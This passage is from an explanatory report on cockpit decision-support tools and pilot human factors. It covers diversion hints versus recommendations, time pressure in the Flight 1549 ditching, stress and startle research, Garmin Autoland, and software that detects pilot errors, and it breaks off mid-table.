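Berlin was a sensible alternative to Hanover, and seven of the eight baseline pilots chose it, but only four of those with continuous support did. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, with braking action reported as "medium to good", and the tool highlighted this in red.

Baseline pilots read the same words in plain text and either said the braking was fine or didn't mention it. Many of the pilots who saw the words in red also thought the braking wasn't critical, but found the colour hard to ignore. One of them said the red made her look more closely at Hanover, even though she knew the runway was acceptable. Three of the eight pilots with continuous support looked specifically for airports without highlights.

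Continuous support was meant to avoid this kind of bias by leaving the choice to the pilot, but red in one airport's row and not in another's already implies a ranking. The tool also showed a warning when a gradually varying quantity crossed a fixed threshold, and many pilots thought the threshold was wrong. In the interviews afterwards, seven pilots stressed that highlights must make sense to be useful.

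A better threshold for wet runways would help in this case. It wouldn't help with the traffic, because the table contains no traffic information to highlight. Pilots might even take a row without highlights to mean that an airport has no problems.

### Why preparation did not always carry over

Hints given during normal flight helped most in the medical emergency, where pilots went almost straight from watching the table to choosing an airport. In the other two scenarios, something came between their preparation and the decision.

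After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they turned to the diversion. The aircraft had moved on by then, so they had to look at the airports again before they could use what they had learned. Some of the benefit remained, since most pilots with continuous support still came up with options of their own, whereas all eight with recommendations started from the tool's list.

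Before the airport closure, pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly. They knew which airports were close, but now needed one near Hamburg that suited the passengers and the airline. Almost all the pilots in this scenario came up with some options themselves, often by asking what the airline preferred. The airline would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Pilots who had recommendations mostly considered those too.

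Zhang and colleagues conclude that pilots tend to return to backward reasoning after such interruptions. The two interruptions probably call for different remedies. After an engine failure, a tool could show how the options have changed since the pilot last looked. For the closure, pilots would need to have prepared a different plan. They could keep two airports in mind, one for landing at once and one for landing near the destination, and check both during the flight.

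### Why pilots disagreed about recommendations

Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or, if their version had none, asked for them. Eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Pilots in favour said a ranking let them concentrate on the good options, and some saw no threat to their authority because questioning the system was part of their job. Opponents felt recommendations took the decision away from them. One pilot imagined a crew saying, "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

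The results of the medical emergency suggest why both sides have a point. A recommendation is useful to a pilot who already has an airport in mind, because it either confirms the choice or gives a reason to reconsider it. One pilot edited the tool's criteria to try to make it recommend the airport he wanted, and reconsidered his decision when this failed. A pilot with no airport in mind has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

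Pilots agreed much more about the rest of the tool. All of them accepted the hints in principle, though they objected to some of the colours. Thirty of the 32 said the tool's greatest value was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have to collect from several sources, and even the baseline version provided that. Several pointed out that crews at some airlines fill in much the same table by hand as part of FOR-DEC. After tests with 14 other pilots, Dominik Niedermeier of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) similarly says in DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) that pilots want a system that prepares and displays the information they need for a diversion.

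Seventeen pilots, however, were unsure what some of the figures in the overview covered, such as whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve. Few of these pilots asked how the system reached its output, which is the usual focus of research on explaining AI. They needed to know exactly what a number meant before they could use it, and misunderstanding the fuel reserve could be more dangerous than not knowing how the system produced a ranking.

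### Work since the experiment

The experiment seems not to have been replicated. LMU Munich's *Tony Zhang* page, which lists the first author's publications up to 2026, includes no further experiment with pilots. The group has nevertheless become more confident about the result. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) write that continuous hints led to less over-reliance than recommendations did. The numbers lean that way, but six pilots against four is weak evidence for that claim.

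Zhang and colleagues tested pilots one at a time, but airliners have a crew of two, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) gave a diversion tool to seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator. The flaps jammed shortly after take-off, which increased fuel consumption and the distance needed to land. The tool ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and spare runway length, weighted equally unless the pilots changed the weights. The crews liked the ranking, mainly because they could understand it, and reported very little workload, averaging 7.41 on a scale of 0 to 100. But no crew flew without the tool, so workload may have been low only because the scenario was easy.

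Another DLR tool is closer to continuous support. It monitors the route and the destination during normal flight and sends the crew updates and recommendations. In *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), eighteen pilots tried it, and its average usability score was about 75 out of 100. How trustworthy they considered it differed very little between two levels of explanation. A later poster, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), suggests that more transparency helps pilots judge whether they trust the system the right amount, without necessarily making them trust it more. Neither study compared hints with recommendations.

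Developers have also started using large language models to give diversion advice. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an assistant that reads the aircraft's data, the weather and the nearby airports. In one scenario it inferred a possible fuel leak from an imbalance between the tanks and ranked airports by priority. Three professional pilots tried the system and praised its diversion advice. Those who followed its instructions resolved problems faster than those who didn't, but with only three pilots this evidence is anecdotal. A pilot who accepts Hanover immediately is also fast, so speed alone is a poor test.

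A language model can also comment on the user's own plan. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried this with 21 people, nearly all experienced investors, who chose funds for an imaginary client. Each person used one assistant that recommended funds and another that asked for a written plan and added comments to it. People felt more confident in their decisions with recommendations (86% against 67%). Once they had seen how their investments performed, more were satisfied with the decisions made with comments (67% against 43%). Investments were spread slightly better across countries with comments and across sectors with recommendations, but the researchers ran no significance tests. People were evenly split on which assistant they preferred overall.

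Investors took about 17 minutes with the commenting assistant and about 9 with the recommending one, and spent 8 of the 17 writing out their plan. A crew in cruise could perhaps spare that time, but the 787 crew diverting to Birmingham could not, because they had about 11 minutes of holding fuel above their reserve.

Some pilots at the simulator suggested a quicker version of the same idea, hiding the recommendation until the pilot has chosen an airport. One captain compared this to letting the first officer speak first, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice tends to agree with it. In other fields, making people decide before they see an AI's answer has reduced over-reliance, though Zhang notes that users dislike it. It also gives them no help while they decide. Hints during normal flight could provide that help, but nobody seems to have tested the two together with pilots.

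## Time to act and the effects of stress

Even a pilot with a plan ready needs time to carry it out. Pinet (2011), in *Traitement de situations inattendues d'extrême urgence en vol*, breaks the response to a sudden event into perception, diagnosis, decision and action. He says pilots have a few seconds for all four, or a minute at most. It helps to add a fifth step, checking the effect, because a pilot who has moved a control or chosen an airport must find out whether it worked while there is still time to try something else.

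time required = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + seeing the effect

Subtracting this from the time available gives the time margin. A second measure, the time pressure, is a ratio:

time pressure = time required / time available

If the time pressure is above 1, the crew can't finish in time. Two crews can have the same margin but different time pressure. A crew that needs 30 seconds out of 60 and a crew that needs 570 out of 600 both have 30 seconds to spare, but the first has a time pressure of 0.5 and the second 0.95. If everything takes a tenth longer than expected, the first crew needs 3 more seconds and still finishes in time, while the second needs 57 more and runs out of time.

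Both figures are estimates because nobody knows in advance how long a diagnosis will take. Designers who assume a fixed reaction time can be badly wrong, as Boeing was with the 737 MAX. The steps can also overlap when two pilots share the work.

### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at 2,818 feet above the ground. The crew landed on the Hudson River and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from the cockpit voice and flight data recorders in its 2010 report.

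| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The captain says both engines are losing power |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail |
| 12 | He takes control from the first officer |
| 22 | He radios that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 39 | The first officer begins the checklist for a double engine failure |
| About 60 | The captain tells the controller they may end up in the Hudson |
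| 120 | He tells the passengers to brace |
| 137 | Having ruled out Teterboro airport, he says they will be in the Hudson |
| 153 | The first officer reports that the engine has not restarted, and the captain calls for flaps |
| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

The crew noticed the problem almost at once, but understanding it and deciding what to do took much longer. The captain first planned to return to LaGuardia, then dropped that plan less than 40 seconds later.

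The river stayed within reach to the end, but the aircraft could glide to a runway only if it turned early enough. To find out how early, the NTSB had pilots fly 20 attempts in an engineering simulator, starting just before the engines failed, and discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions. Pilots reached a runway in eight of the remaining 15 attempts, landing in five of seven on LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six on its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro.

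These pilots had been briefed and turned towards the airport immediately, so they spent almost no time noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. Nearly half of their attempts still failed. The NTSB then allowed 35 seconds for a crew to recognise the loss of thrust and choose a course of action. It ran this version once, to runway 13, and the attempt failed. It is unclear from the report whether that run is one of the 15.

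A single run can't establish the exact deadline, but it suggests that the chance to turn back disappeared within the first 35 seconds. Suppose the last useful moment was 20 seconds after the strike. A crew that needed 35 seconds to decide would have had a margin of minus 15 seconds and a time pressure of 1.75. By contrast, the captain still had 75 seconds left for the river landing when he told the controller where they were going.

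The captain also considered whether he could correct a mistake. He told investigators that returning to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had found on the way back that he couldn't reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. In terms of the five steps, he would have seen the effect of his decision too late to use what he learned. The NTSB agreed that the river offered the best chance of survival. It also pointed out how much luck helped, since the water was calm, visibility was good and ferries were close by.

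The checklist made the time pressure worse. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet. A crew starting at that height would have more than 12 minutes at the checklist's average descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute. The checklist also includes two 30-second waits. Flight 1549's crew completed about a third of it and never reached the part about ditching (landing on water). The airline's simulator exercise also started high, at 25,000 feet, and always ended with an engine running again.

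The captain started the auxiliary power unit from memory, as the crew never reached that step in the checklist. This kept the electrical power on and preserved the computer protections against a stall. Few crews do so well without a suitable checklist. The NTSB cites a 2005 NASA review of voluntary safety reports, in which crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies well but only about 7% of the others. Part of that gap probably exists because the emergencies without a good checklist are also the hardest.

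### What acute stress does to a pilot

Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, reviewed the research for NASA. On the model they use, a pilot who feels able to cope with a difficult situation may concentrate and perform better. Stress becomes harmful when the situation is threatening and the pilot doubts he or she can manage it, because the resulting anxiety disrupts attention and working memory.

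People direct their attention partly by their goals and partly by whatever stands out. Anxiety shifts the balance towards what stands out. An alarm can therefore pull an anxious pilot away from a more important task, and switching between tasks in an orderly way gets harder. If the alarm concerns the most important task, the same shift may help.

Working memory holds the few items a person is using at the moment, such as a fuel figure and the distance to an airport. Anxious thoughts take up some of that space, so normally easy sums become difficult and the pilot may fail to update his or her picture of the situation. People under stress also decide more hurriedly and less systematically, and consider fewer alternatives. They share less information with their team, which weakens the check that a second pilot is supposed to provide.

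Well-practised skills hold up better under stress because they need little attention. Dismukes and colleagues found this pattern in 212 crew errors from 12 airline accidents. Misunderstanding or misjudging the situation accounted for 50 errors, poor handling of competing tasks for 36, forgotten actions for 36 and communication for 30. Only 16 were poor decisions, and only 10 were errors in physically carrying out an action.

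If those proportions are roughly right, a machine that only proposes decisions addresses a small part of the problem. But the count includes only accidents, and it can't separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure or unfamiliarity. Most of the laboratory research behind the review also tested non-experts on simple tasks.

Flight 1549 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of stress from other causes. The captain said he had concentrated so intensely on the flight path that his attention narrowed. He thought he had kept to the best gliding speed, but the aircraft flew slower for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload, and found that it contributed to the hard touchdown.

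Ditching is also difficult in itself. The NTSB had pilots practise it 14 times in the simulator, aiming for a descent angle of half a degree, and discarded two runs. In 11 of the other 12, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees in the actual ditching. Those pilots were in no danger and knew what was coming, so stress can't be the whole explanation.

### Startle and surprise

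Startle is a fast physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a bang. Surprise is the discovery that events don't match what the pilot expected. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that each can occur without the other. A slowly developing fault can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud noise can startle a pilot who expected it.

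Startle and surprise also delay the pilot in different ways. Startle causes a burst of stress. Surprise forces the pilot to work out a new explanation of what is happening before choosing a response, which takes effort and working memory. A pilot who is both startled and surprised has to work out that explanation while stress leaves less mental capacity for it.

Landman and colleagues mainly measured surprise. Each of their 20 airline pilots recovered from the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without. To mislead the pilots before the surprise stall, the researchers told them that a new part of the session, about spatial disorientation, had begun. They then asked each pilot to rate their sickness on a scale mounted low in the cockpit, just as a tailwind began to reduce the airspeed.

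Pilots took 4.12 seconds to make their first control response when a stall surprised them, compared with 2.02 seconds when they expected it. They were slower when surprised partly because they were looking away from the instruments. More importantly, 16 of the 20 began correctly by lowering the nose when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. All of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of height.

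The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unexpected stall and 1.4 in the expected one, and their startle at 4.3 and 1.2. Their anxiety did not differ significantly between the two stalls. This suggests that surprise can disrupt a practised procedure even when the pilot is not much more frightened than usual. There is less evidence about startle by itself. Landman and colleagues cite a 2016 simulator study by Martin and colleagues in which pilots responded later to an event when it came with a startling stimulus.

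In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) tested whether pilots can learn to recover from startle and surprise. They taught 12 airline pilots a routine called COOL, in which the pilot calms down with a deep breath and relaxed shoulders, observes the instruments aloud, outlines what might be wrong, and leads by making a plan and following it. Another 12 pilots practised the same failures without the routine. Each of the 24 then flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft alone through four new problems, including cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail.

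| Share of criteria met, on average | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions | 60% | 34% |

The routine improved pilots' decisions without improving their diagnosis. Pilots who couldn't tell what had gone wrong could still make cautious choices, such as flying higher or setting the flaps early, while they had room to recover. But it also made their immediate handling worse. When the cargo slid back and the nose pitched up, at least five pilots began reading out their instruments before bringing the nose down, even though the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first.

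The time margin explains both results. A pause of several seconds does little harm when a pilot has minutes to decide, but it is very dangerous when the aircraft is about to stall. Some of the pilots thought the routine might suit airline flying better, because there is usually much less time pressure when a problem begins in cruise. The pilots had also learned the routine just before the test and may have been too eager to use it.

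In an earlier trial for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, forty KLM pilots trained in a similar technique. They rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average, according to Landman and colleagues, but the trial did not test whether the pilots made better decisions.

### How long pilots take to decide

Some pilots also take longer to decide than others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory processing sensitivity predicts pilot decision time via indecisiveness*, tested 51 cadets in a fixed Boeing 737-800 simulator. Each cadet flew two approaches with windshear at 400 feet, one of them after an engine failure. The researchers timed how long each cadet took to announce whether to land or go around after the windshear stopped. At a typical 140 knots on a normal slope, the aircraft would have reached the runway in just under half a minute.

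Cadets who scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to noise, crowds and other stimulation took longer to decide than low scorers (p = 0.008). They also flew worse with the failed engine. Zhou and colleagues attribute the delay to indecisiveness, and report that the link between the two was stronger in cadets with more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

The difference in decision time is fairly convincing, though comparing only the top and bottom 27% of scorers makes it look larger than it would be among ordinary pilots. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers calculated that testing the part about brain activity required at least 150 people. The cadets were also all men aged 21 to 23, and experience may reduce the effect.

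Workload is harder to judge from the outside. In *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training*, Ulvr, Michenka and colleagues (2026) had 25 student pilots fly a 20-minute instrument approach in a simulated Cessna 172. Several kept the aircraft close to its target height and speed despite a raised heart rate or a high workload rating. They may have been coping comfortably, or they may have been using up the capacity they would need for the next problem. Equipment that senses a pilot's mental state would have to distinguish between these two cases.

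Accurate flying is therefore a poor guide to how fast a pilot could handle something new. A low workload rating isn't much better, because it applies only to the problem the pilot has just solved.

### How a machine can gain time

Dismukes and colleagues argue that designers often assume a pilot in an emergency will think as well as one sitting safely on the ground. They want tools that help crews understand a changing situation, keep their place in a checklist, move between tasks and drop a plan that no longer fits. Each would shorten the time crews need. Tools can also speed up decisions, as hints and recommendations did after the engine failure in the diversion experiment.

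Detecting a problem earlier or more precisely gives pilots more time at the start of an emergency. Flight 1549's first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that the geese had damaged too badly to restart. The engine sensors could show that something was wrong, but not what kind of damage had occurred. The US Navy and its partners had already demonstrated a damage-sensing system on a fighter engine, and NASA began similar work on an airliner engine in 2002. Both projects ended for lack of money. The NTSB recommended finishing the technology and then requiring it on airliners.

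Saving 30 to 40 seconds would probably not have got the aircraft back to LaGuardia, because a turn was almost certainly too late by the time the first officer began the checklist, 39 seconds after the bird strike. But he could have used the time to prepare to land on the river or to watch the airspeed.

A machine can also keep the aircraft stable while the pilots think, as the autopilot does in ordinary flight. On Flight 1549 the captain was flying by hand, and the A320's computers limited how far he could raise the nose, which protected the aircraft from a stall when it was too slow. But according to Airbus's simulation, this protection also weakened his nose-up commands below 100 feet, just as he was trying to soften the touchdown.

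Postponing tasks and messages is risky. In the last minute and a half of the flight, the A320's ground proximity systems issued 15 alerts. Airbus had ranked the aircraft's warnings so that crews wouldn't hear too many at once, and the ground alerts blocked the low-speed warning. The pilots didn't know they were too slow, but they already knew they were close to the surface because they were trying to land on it.

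A better ranking would account for what the crew is trying to do. Airbus's separate ditching checklist includes a step to switch off the ground alerts, but the ditching section of the checklist this crew was using omitted that step.

A display could also show the time remaining, most simply by dividing height by descent rate. Between 15:29 and 15:30, Flight 1549 descended from 1,200 to 200 feet. At that rate it would have reached the water 72 seconds after 15:29. It actually took 103 seconds, partly because the aircraft briefly climbed as the flaps came out. An error of half a minute is large when so little time is left, so the display would need to show a range of times.

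A countdown to reaching the water would also have been less useful than a countdown to the last possible turn for LaGuardia. An ideal display would give a separate deadline for each option and remove each option once it was no longer possible. It might have saved the crew the half minute they spent discussing Teterboro. But it might also do harm, because a shrinking number is the sort of threatening signal that captures an anxious person's attention. A simulator trial could compare a number with a less alarming cue, such as a runway that fades from the map.

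### An automatic landing in Colorado

Pilots gain the most time when the aircraft takes over the flying. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that two Garmin systems, Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland, then engaged automatically because the cabin pressure had fallen too low. Emergency Descent Mode starts a descent when that happens, according to The Air Current. Autoland then flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it.

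It was the first time Autoland had landed an aircraft in a real emergency. Neither pilot was incapacitated. They did not switch the system on, but FlightGlobal quotes the operator as saying that they "consciously elected" to let it keep control. The Federal Aviation Administration said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (ABC News, 2025).

The operator's chief executive, quoted by AIN, explained the decision by saying that the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and that the pilots did not know why the pressure had gone. The pilots monitored the system and tried to communicate while it flew the aircraft. Of the five steps, the system took over most of the acting, so the pilots could spend their time understanding the problem and checking the result.

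Another reason was the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". Presumably the pilots would have lost all its help if they had taken back any task. A system that kept flying while they chose the airport or talked to controllers might have suited two healthy pilots better. Garmin's design makes more sense for a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot.

The landing shows that the system works in bad conditions and that trained pilots may prefer it to flying by hand. Whether using it was safer is unknown, because nobody knows how well the pilots would have landed themselves. Most public information about their reasoning also comes from the company that operated the aircraft.

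### When there is too little to do

Taking work away from pilots can also slow them down. A pilot who has had little to do for hours may watch the instruments less closely, and will then need longer to notice and understand a fault. Landman and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of automated flight may weaken a pilot's overview of the situation. Ulvr and colleagues note that automation often reduces manual work but adds monitoring.

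Textbooks have often illustrated this problem with an upside-down U, in which performance peaks at a moderate level of stress. *Stress and Workload Assessment in Aviation* (Masi, Amprimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers no longer regard the curve as accurate, because too many other factors matter. Dismukes and colleagues add that it is usually drawn as an idealised shape, without data points. Designers therefore can't use it to find the right amount of work for a pilot. The concern about vigilance still holds, because a pilot can miss a fault through inattention even if the curve is wrong.

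How much a lapse matters depends on the time available. Suppose a crew in cruise has 20 minutes to choose an airport and normally needs five. If the pilots take an extra minute to get their bearings, time pressure (time needed divided by time available) rises only from 0.25 to 0.3. The crew of Flight 1549 had less than a minute in which they could have turned back. Underload is most dangerous when a quiet flight can suddenly require a response within seconds, for instance when an autopilot disconnects without warning.

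Designers can respond by moving work into the quiet periods instead of removing it. Hints about diversion airports during cruise do this by giving pilots a reason to check the weather and fuel before anything goes wrong. The diversion experiment doesn't settle whether hints also keep pilots vigilant, because its pilots had only a couple of minutes of quiet flight in the simulator, which is too short a time to get bored.

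Airlines can also have pilots do some of the flying by hand, which maintains their manual skills as well as their attention. An automated system can monitor for slow changes that people tend to miss, though pilots may then monitor even less themselves. After a long quiet stretch, the automation could keep flying for a few seconds while a display shows what has changed, so that the pilots can look before they act.

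Checking whether the alternate airport still has room for another aircraft keeps a pilot as busy as a task invented just to maintain alertness, and the pilot may need the answer later. Invented tasks seem a worse idea because they would compete with the instruments for attention. To test whether these measures work, researchers would have to make pilots sit through several uneventful hours before a failure, then time each step of the response.

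## Feedback on pilots' own errors

A crew with time in hand can correct its own mistakes, but only if someone notices them. René Amalberti argued in 2002 that skilled operators normally make many errors and recover from most of them. They also tolerate an incomplete understanding of the situation, as long as they know enough for the next step. They stay safe largely by heeding internal warning signs and knowing their own limits. For example, a pilot who has just misheard two radio calls may take this as a reason to slow down or give the other pilot a task.

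On this view, pilots need to know when their errors are piling up or starting to matter, but they don't need a comment on every one. Amalberti argued that automation hides the loss of control from the operator. If a crew leaves a fuel valve in the wrong position and one wing slowly becomes heavier, the autopilot can hold the wings level for a long time, so the pilots may feel nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit. He also argued that automation's immediate corrections disturb how the operator sets priorities. A pilot steering around a storm may knowingly leave a radio on the wrong frequency for a minute, and an alert that requires immediate correction would make the pilot deal with the radio first.

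That complaint assumes that pilots know about the errors they leave uncorrected, and often they don't.

### How people notice an error

Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, sorts errors into the common categories of slips, lapses and mistakes. A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly. In one of her cases, a controller cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet, and the captain understood but dialled in 3,000. A lapse is a forgotten action. A mistake is a wrong intention. For example, another captain, new to his aircraft, waited for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose to land. He didn't know that the callouts do not occur in a fast descent, and he landed very hard.

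Alexander reviews a study in which the psychologist Sellen asked 75 people to report their everyday errors and how they had noticed them.

| How people noticed | Share of errors | What this could look like in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| From the outcome | 39.5% | The radio goes quiet because the pilot retuned the wrong channel |
| Through another person | 15.6% | A controller asks about the aircraft's altitude |
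| From the action itself | 11.2% | A pilot feels that the lever in his hand is the wrong one |
| From a blocked action | 7.6% | The flight computer rejects an entry |

The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately. A forgotten action has no immediate effect to notice, so people usually discover it when something reminds them.

These figures cover only errors that people noticed. To find out how many they miss, researchers have to record the errors independently. In one such experiment, 16 people solving statistics problems caught 69% of their errors. They found 87% of the errors in carrying out a method, but only 52% of the errors in choosing one. In another, database users caught 1,097 of 1,277 errors, or 86%, but missed between 18% and 32% of those that came from faulty knowledge. Someone who carries out a bad plan correctly gets the result they expected, so nothing seems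 wrong.

People at work can miss many of their own errors. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Thomas and Petrilli (2004) report in *Error Management Training* that observers on normal airline flights have found that crews make between one and five errors per flight and fail to detect up to half of them. Most do no harm because the system has other defences.

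This supports Amalberti's view that errors are normal, but weakens his claim that experts recover most of them. Some apparent recoveries are probably errors that never mattered. But an observer can't always tell whether a pilot missed an error or noticed it and left it alone, so the true share of missed errors may be lower.

### Which errors get through

Alexander also analysed 245 reports that airline crews had sent to the confidential US incident reporting system. Of the errors for which she could identify who noticed, air traffic controllers caught 53%, the pilot who made the error 24%, the other pilot 19%, and other people on the ground the rest. These figures understate the share of errors that crews catch, because a pilot who corrects a wrong altitude within seconds has nothing to report.

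The reports are more useful for showing which errors go unnoticed long enough to cause trouble. Only 20% were slips, compared with 41% lapses and 38% mistakes. Interruptions, for instance by a flight attendant, contributed to 20 of the lapses and none of the slips. Crews who caught a lapse themselves most often did so during a routine check. Repeating a check after an interruption is therefore one of the better defences against forgetting.

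Many of the mistakes began with a misunderstanding between pilot and controller. A pilot who has misheard an altitude can fly to it perfectly and see nothing wrong. The controller knows both the altitude he assigned and the one the aircraft is flying to, so he can see the difference.

The evidence on whether automation hides errors is mixed. In a 1991 study of reported altitude deviations that Alexander cites, crews noticed about 100 of 186 themselves on automated flight decks, and about 70 of 185 on conventional ones. Automation may therefore help pilots notice an error in a quantity that it displays and monitors. Alexander's own reports suggest a different problem, with errors by the pilot who is not flying. That pilot made 26% of the crew errors on automated aircraft and 13% on conventional ones. On automated aircraft, the pilot who is not flying often sets targets such as the next altitude,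 and the other pilot may not see the entry.

### How expert pilots catch themselves and each other

Thomas and Petrilli interviewed 14 airline instructors and training captains, who had between 6,000 and 17,000 flying hours. The pilots each recalled errors they had made or witnessed, and explained how those errors were found and corrected.

The pilots described warning signs much like Amalberti's. Several treated leaving their "comfort zone", or suddenly feeling rushed, as a reason to stop and look for something they had missed. They also set themselves "gates", points by which the aircraft should have reached a certain state. One pilot expected a colleague to have slowed down and begun extending the flaps about 15 miles out. If that hadn't happened, he started asking questions.

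Another pilot had trained himself to pause whenever he reached for the auxiliary power unit switch and ask whether the crew needed the unit on or off. The pause brings a routine movement back under conscious control just before a slip can happen. Pilots also stressed that they should expect to make errors. When the aircraft does something odd, a pilot who doesn't expect to be wrong sometimes will look for a fault in the aircraft instead of checking what he entered.

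High workload makes pilots more likely to make errors. Like stress, it also leaves them less attention for monitoring themselves. They therefore need outside help most when they are least able to deal with it.

The captains take this into account when they help each other, and begin by saying as little as possible. A pilot who sees that a colleague has forgotten to slow down might ask where he plans to decelerate. One captain says the altitude at which an action is due and leaves the other pilot to remember the action. This spares the other pilot embarrassment, and a pilot who works out the correction also catches up with the flight.

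If a question isn't enough, captains at one airline say what is wrong, for example that the aircraft is too high and too fast. If nothing happens, they repeat it and add what to do. If there is still no response, they take control.

These are experienced pilots' beliefs about what works, and the interviews did not test whether these pilots catch more errors than others. Still, the three steps match the strength of the help to the time left, which many cockpit warnings can't do because they have only one way of getting attention.

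### How a machine can find an error

To identify an error, a machine needs some representation of what the pilot is trying to do. Todd Callantine describes one solution, the Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS), in *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, the proceedings edited by Johnson (2002). He tested it on data from real flights of a Boeing 757 that NASA used for research.

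CATS infers the pilots' intention from the state of the aircraft and the instructions air traffic control has given them. In Callantine's example, the aircraft was level at 12,000 feet when a controller cleared it to climb to 16,000. The software could reasonably infer that the crew wanted to climb.

CATS then determines which actions should follow. Its model divides flying the aircraft into smaller and smaller tasks, down to operating individual switches and knobs, and lists the conditions under which a pilot should perform each one. The crew had not yet entered the new altitude, so CATS predicted that one of them would turn the altitude knob.

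CATS then compares the prediction with what the pilots do. One pilot instead pressed the switch for VNAV, a mode that follows the vertical path planned by the flight computer. CATS waited for more data before judging the action, because a pilot can sometimes do the right thing in an unexpected way. VNAV couldn't engage without a new altitude and the aircraft stayed level, so CATS marked the action as an error.

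The pilot started to enter the altitude, pressed VNAV again too early, finished the entry and then selected a different climb mode. CATS had predicted VNAV but accepted the other mode as an alternative, because it engaged and the aircraft could climb. The crew switched to VNAV about 42 seconds after the episode began. They had corrected everything themselves, and nothing dangerous had happened.

This convincingly shows that software can detect such errors, but one episode is little evidence of how often it would miss errors or flag correct actions. The test crew also did not have to follow the procedures in the model. CATS had no data from the keypad that pilots use to program the flight computer, and an observer in the cockpit had to supply the clearances. If clearances were in digital form, a similar system could catch a pilot who had misheard an altitude. It might also wrongly flag a pilot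 who turned to avoid a storm before getting permission.

A monitor for use in flight would then have to assess the consequences, which CATS was not designed to do. Suppose the captain who dialled in 3,000 feet instead of 8,000 is descending through 10,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft will pass 8,000 feet in 80 seconds. If he needs 20 seconds to respond to an alert, the monitor can allow him up to 60 seconds to notice the error himself. In practice it should alert him sooner, since the 80 and 20 seconds are both estimates. If he had entered 3,000 feet while level at 8,000 and selected a descent, the aircraft would leave its assigned altitude almost at once, so the monitor would have no reason to delay the alert.

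### Why most alerts could be wrong

The monitor should also interrupt only when an apparent error is likely enough to justify it. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because pilots perform most actions correctly. In a hypothetical example, pilots make errors in 2% of their actions, and a monitor detects 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct actions. About 73% of its alerts would then be false.

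In 1,000 actions there are 20 errors, and the monitor catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 correct actions. The share of alerts that are correct is therefore:

18 / (18 + 49) = 18 / 67 = 0.27

Nearly three out of four alerts are wrong. Even if the monitor caught all 20 errors, only 29% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of correct actions would raise that share to about 65%. Designers could also limit the monitor to actions that pilots often get wrong. If pilots made errors in 10% of those, two thirds of the alerts would be correct even at the original 5% false-alarm rate.

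Waiting before issuing an alert can also help. Suppose that in ten seconds the pilots correct half of the 18 errors themselves, and new data lets the monitor clear 40 of the 49 correct actions. It would then issue 18 alerts, nine of them for real errors. This would also address part of Amalberti's complaint, because pilots would get fewer interruptions about errors they were already handling.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would cause. If 27% of alerts are correct, an alert is worthwhile on average only when catching a real error prevents nearly four times as much harm as an interruption causes. Catching a wrong altitude near mountains easily meets that test, but catching an unnecessary press of a switch, like the one on the 757, does not.

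### Display, question, critique or block

The same suspected error can reach the pilot in several ways. Here the monitor has noticed that the selected altitude doesn't match the clearance.

| Form | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent display | The selected altitude changes colour | The pilot may not look |
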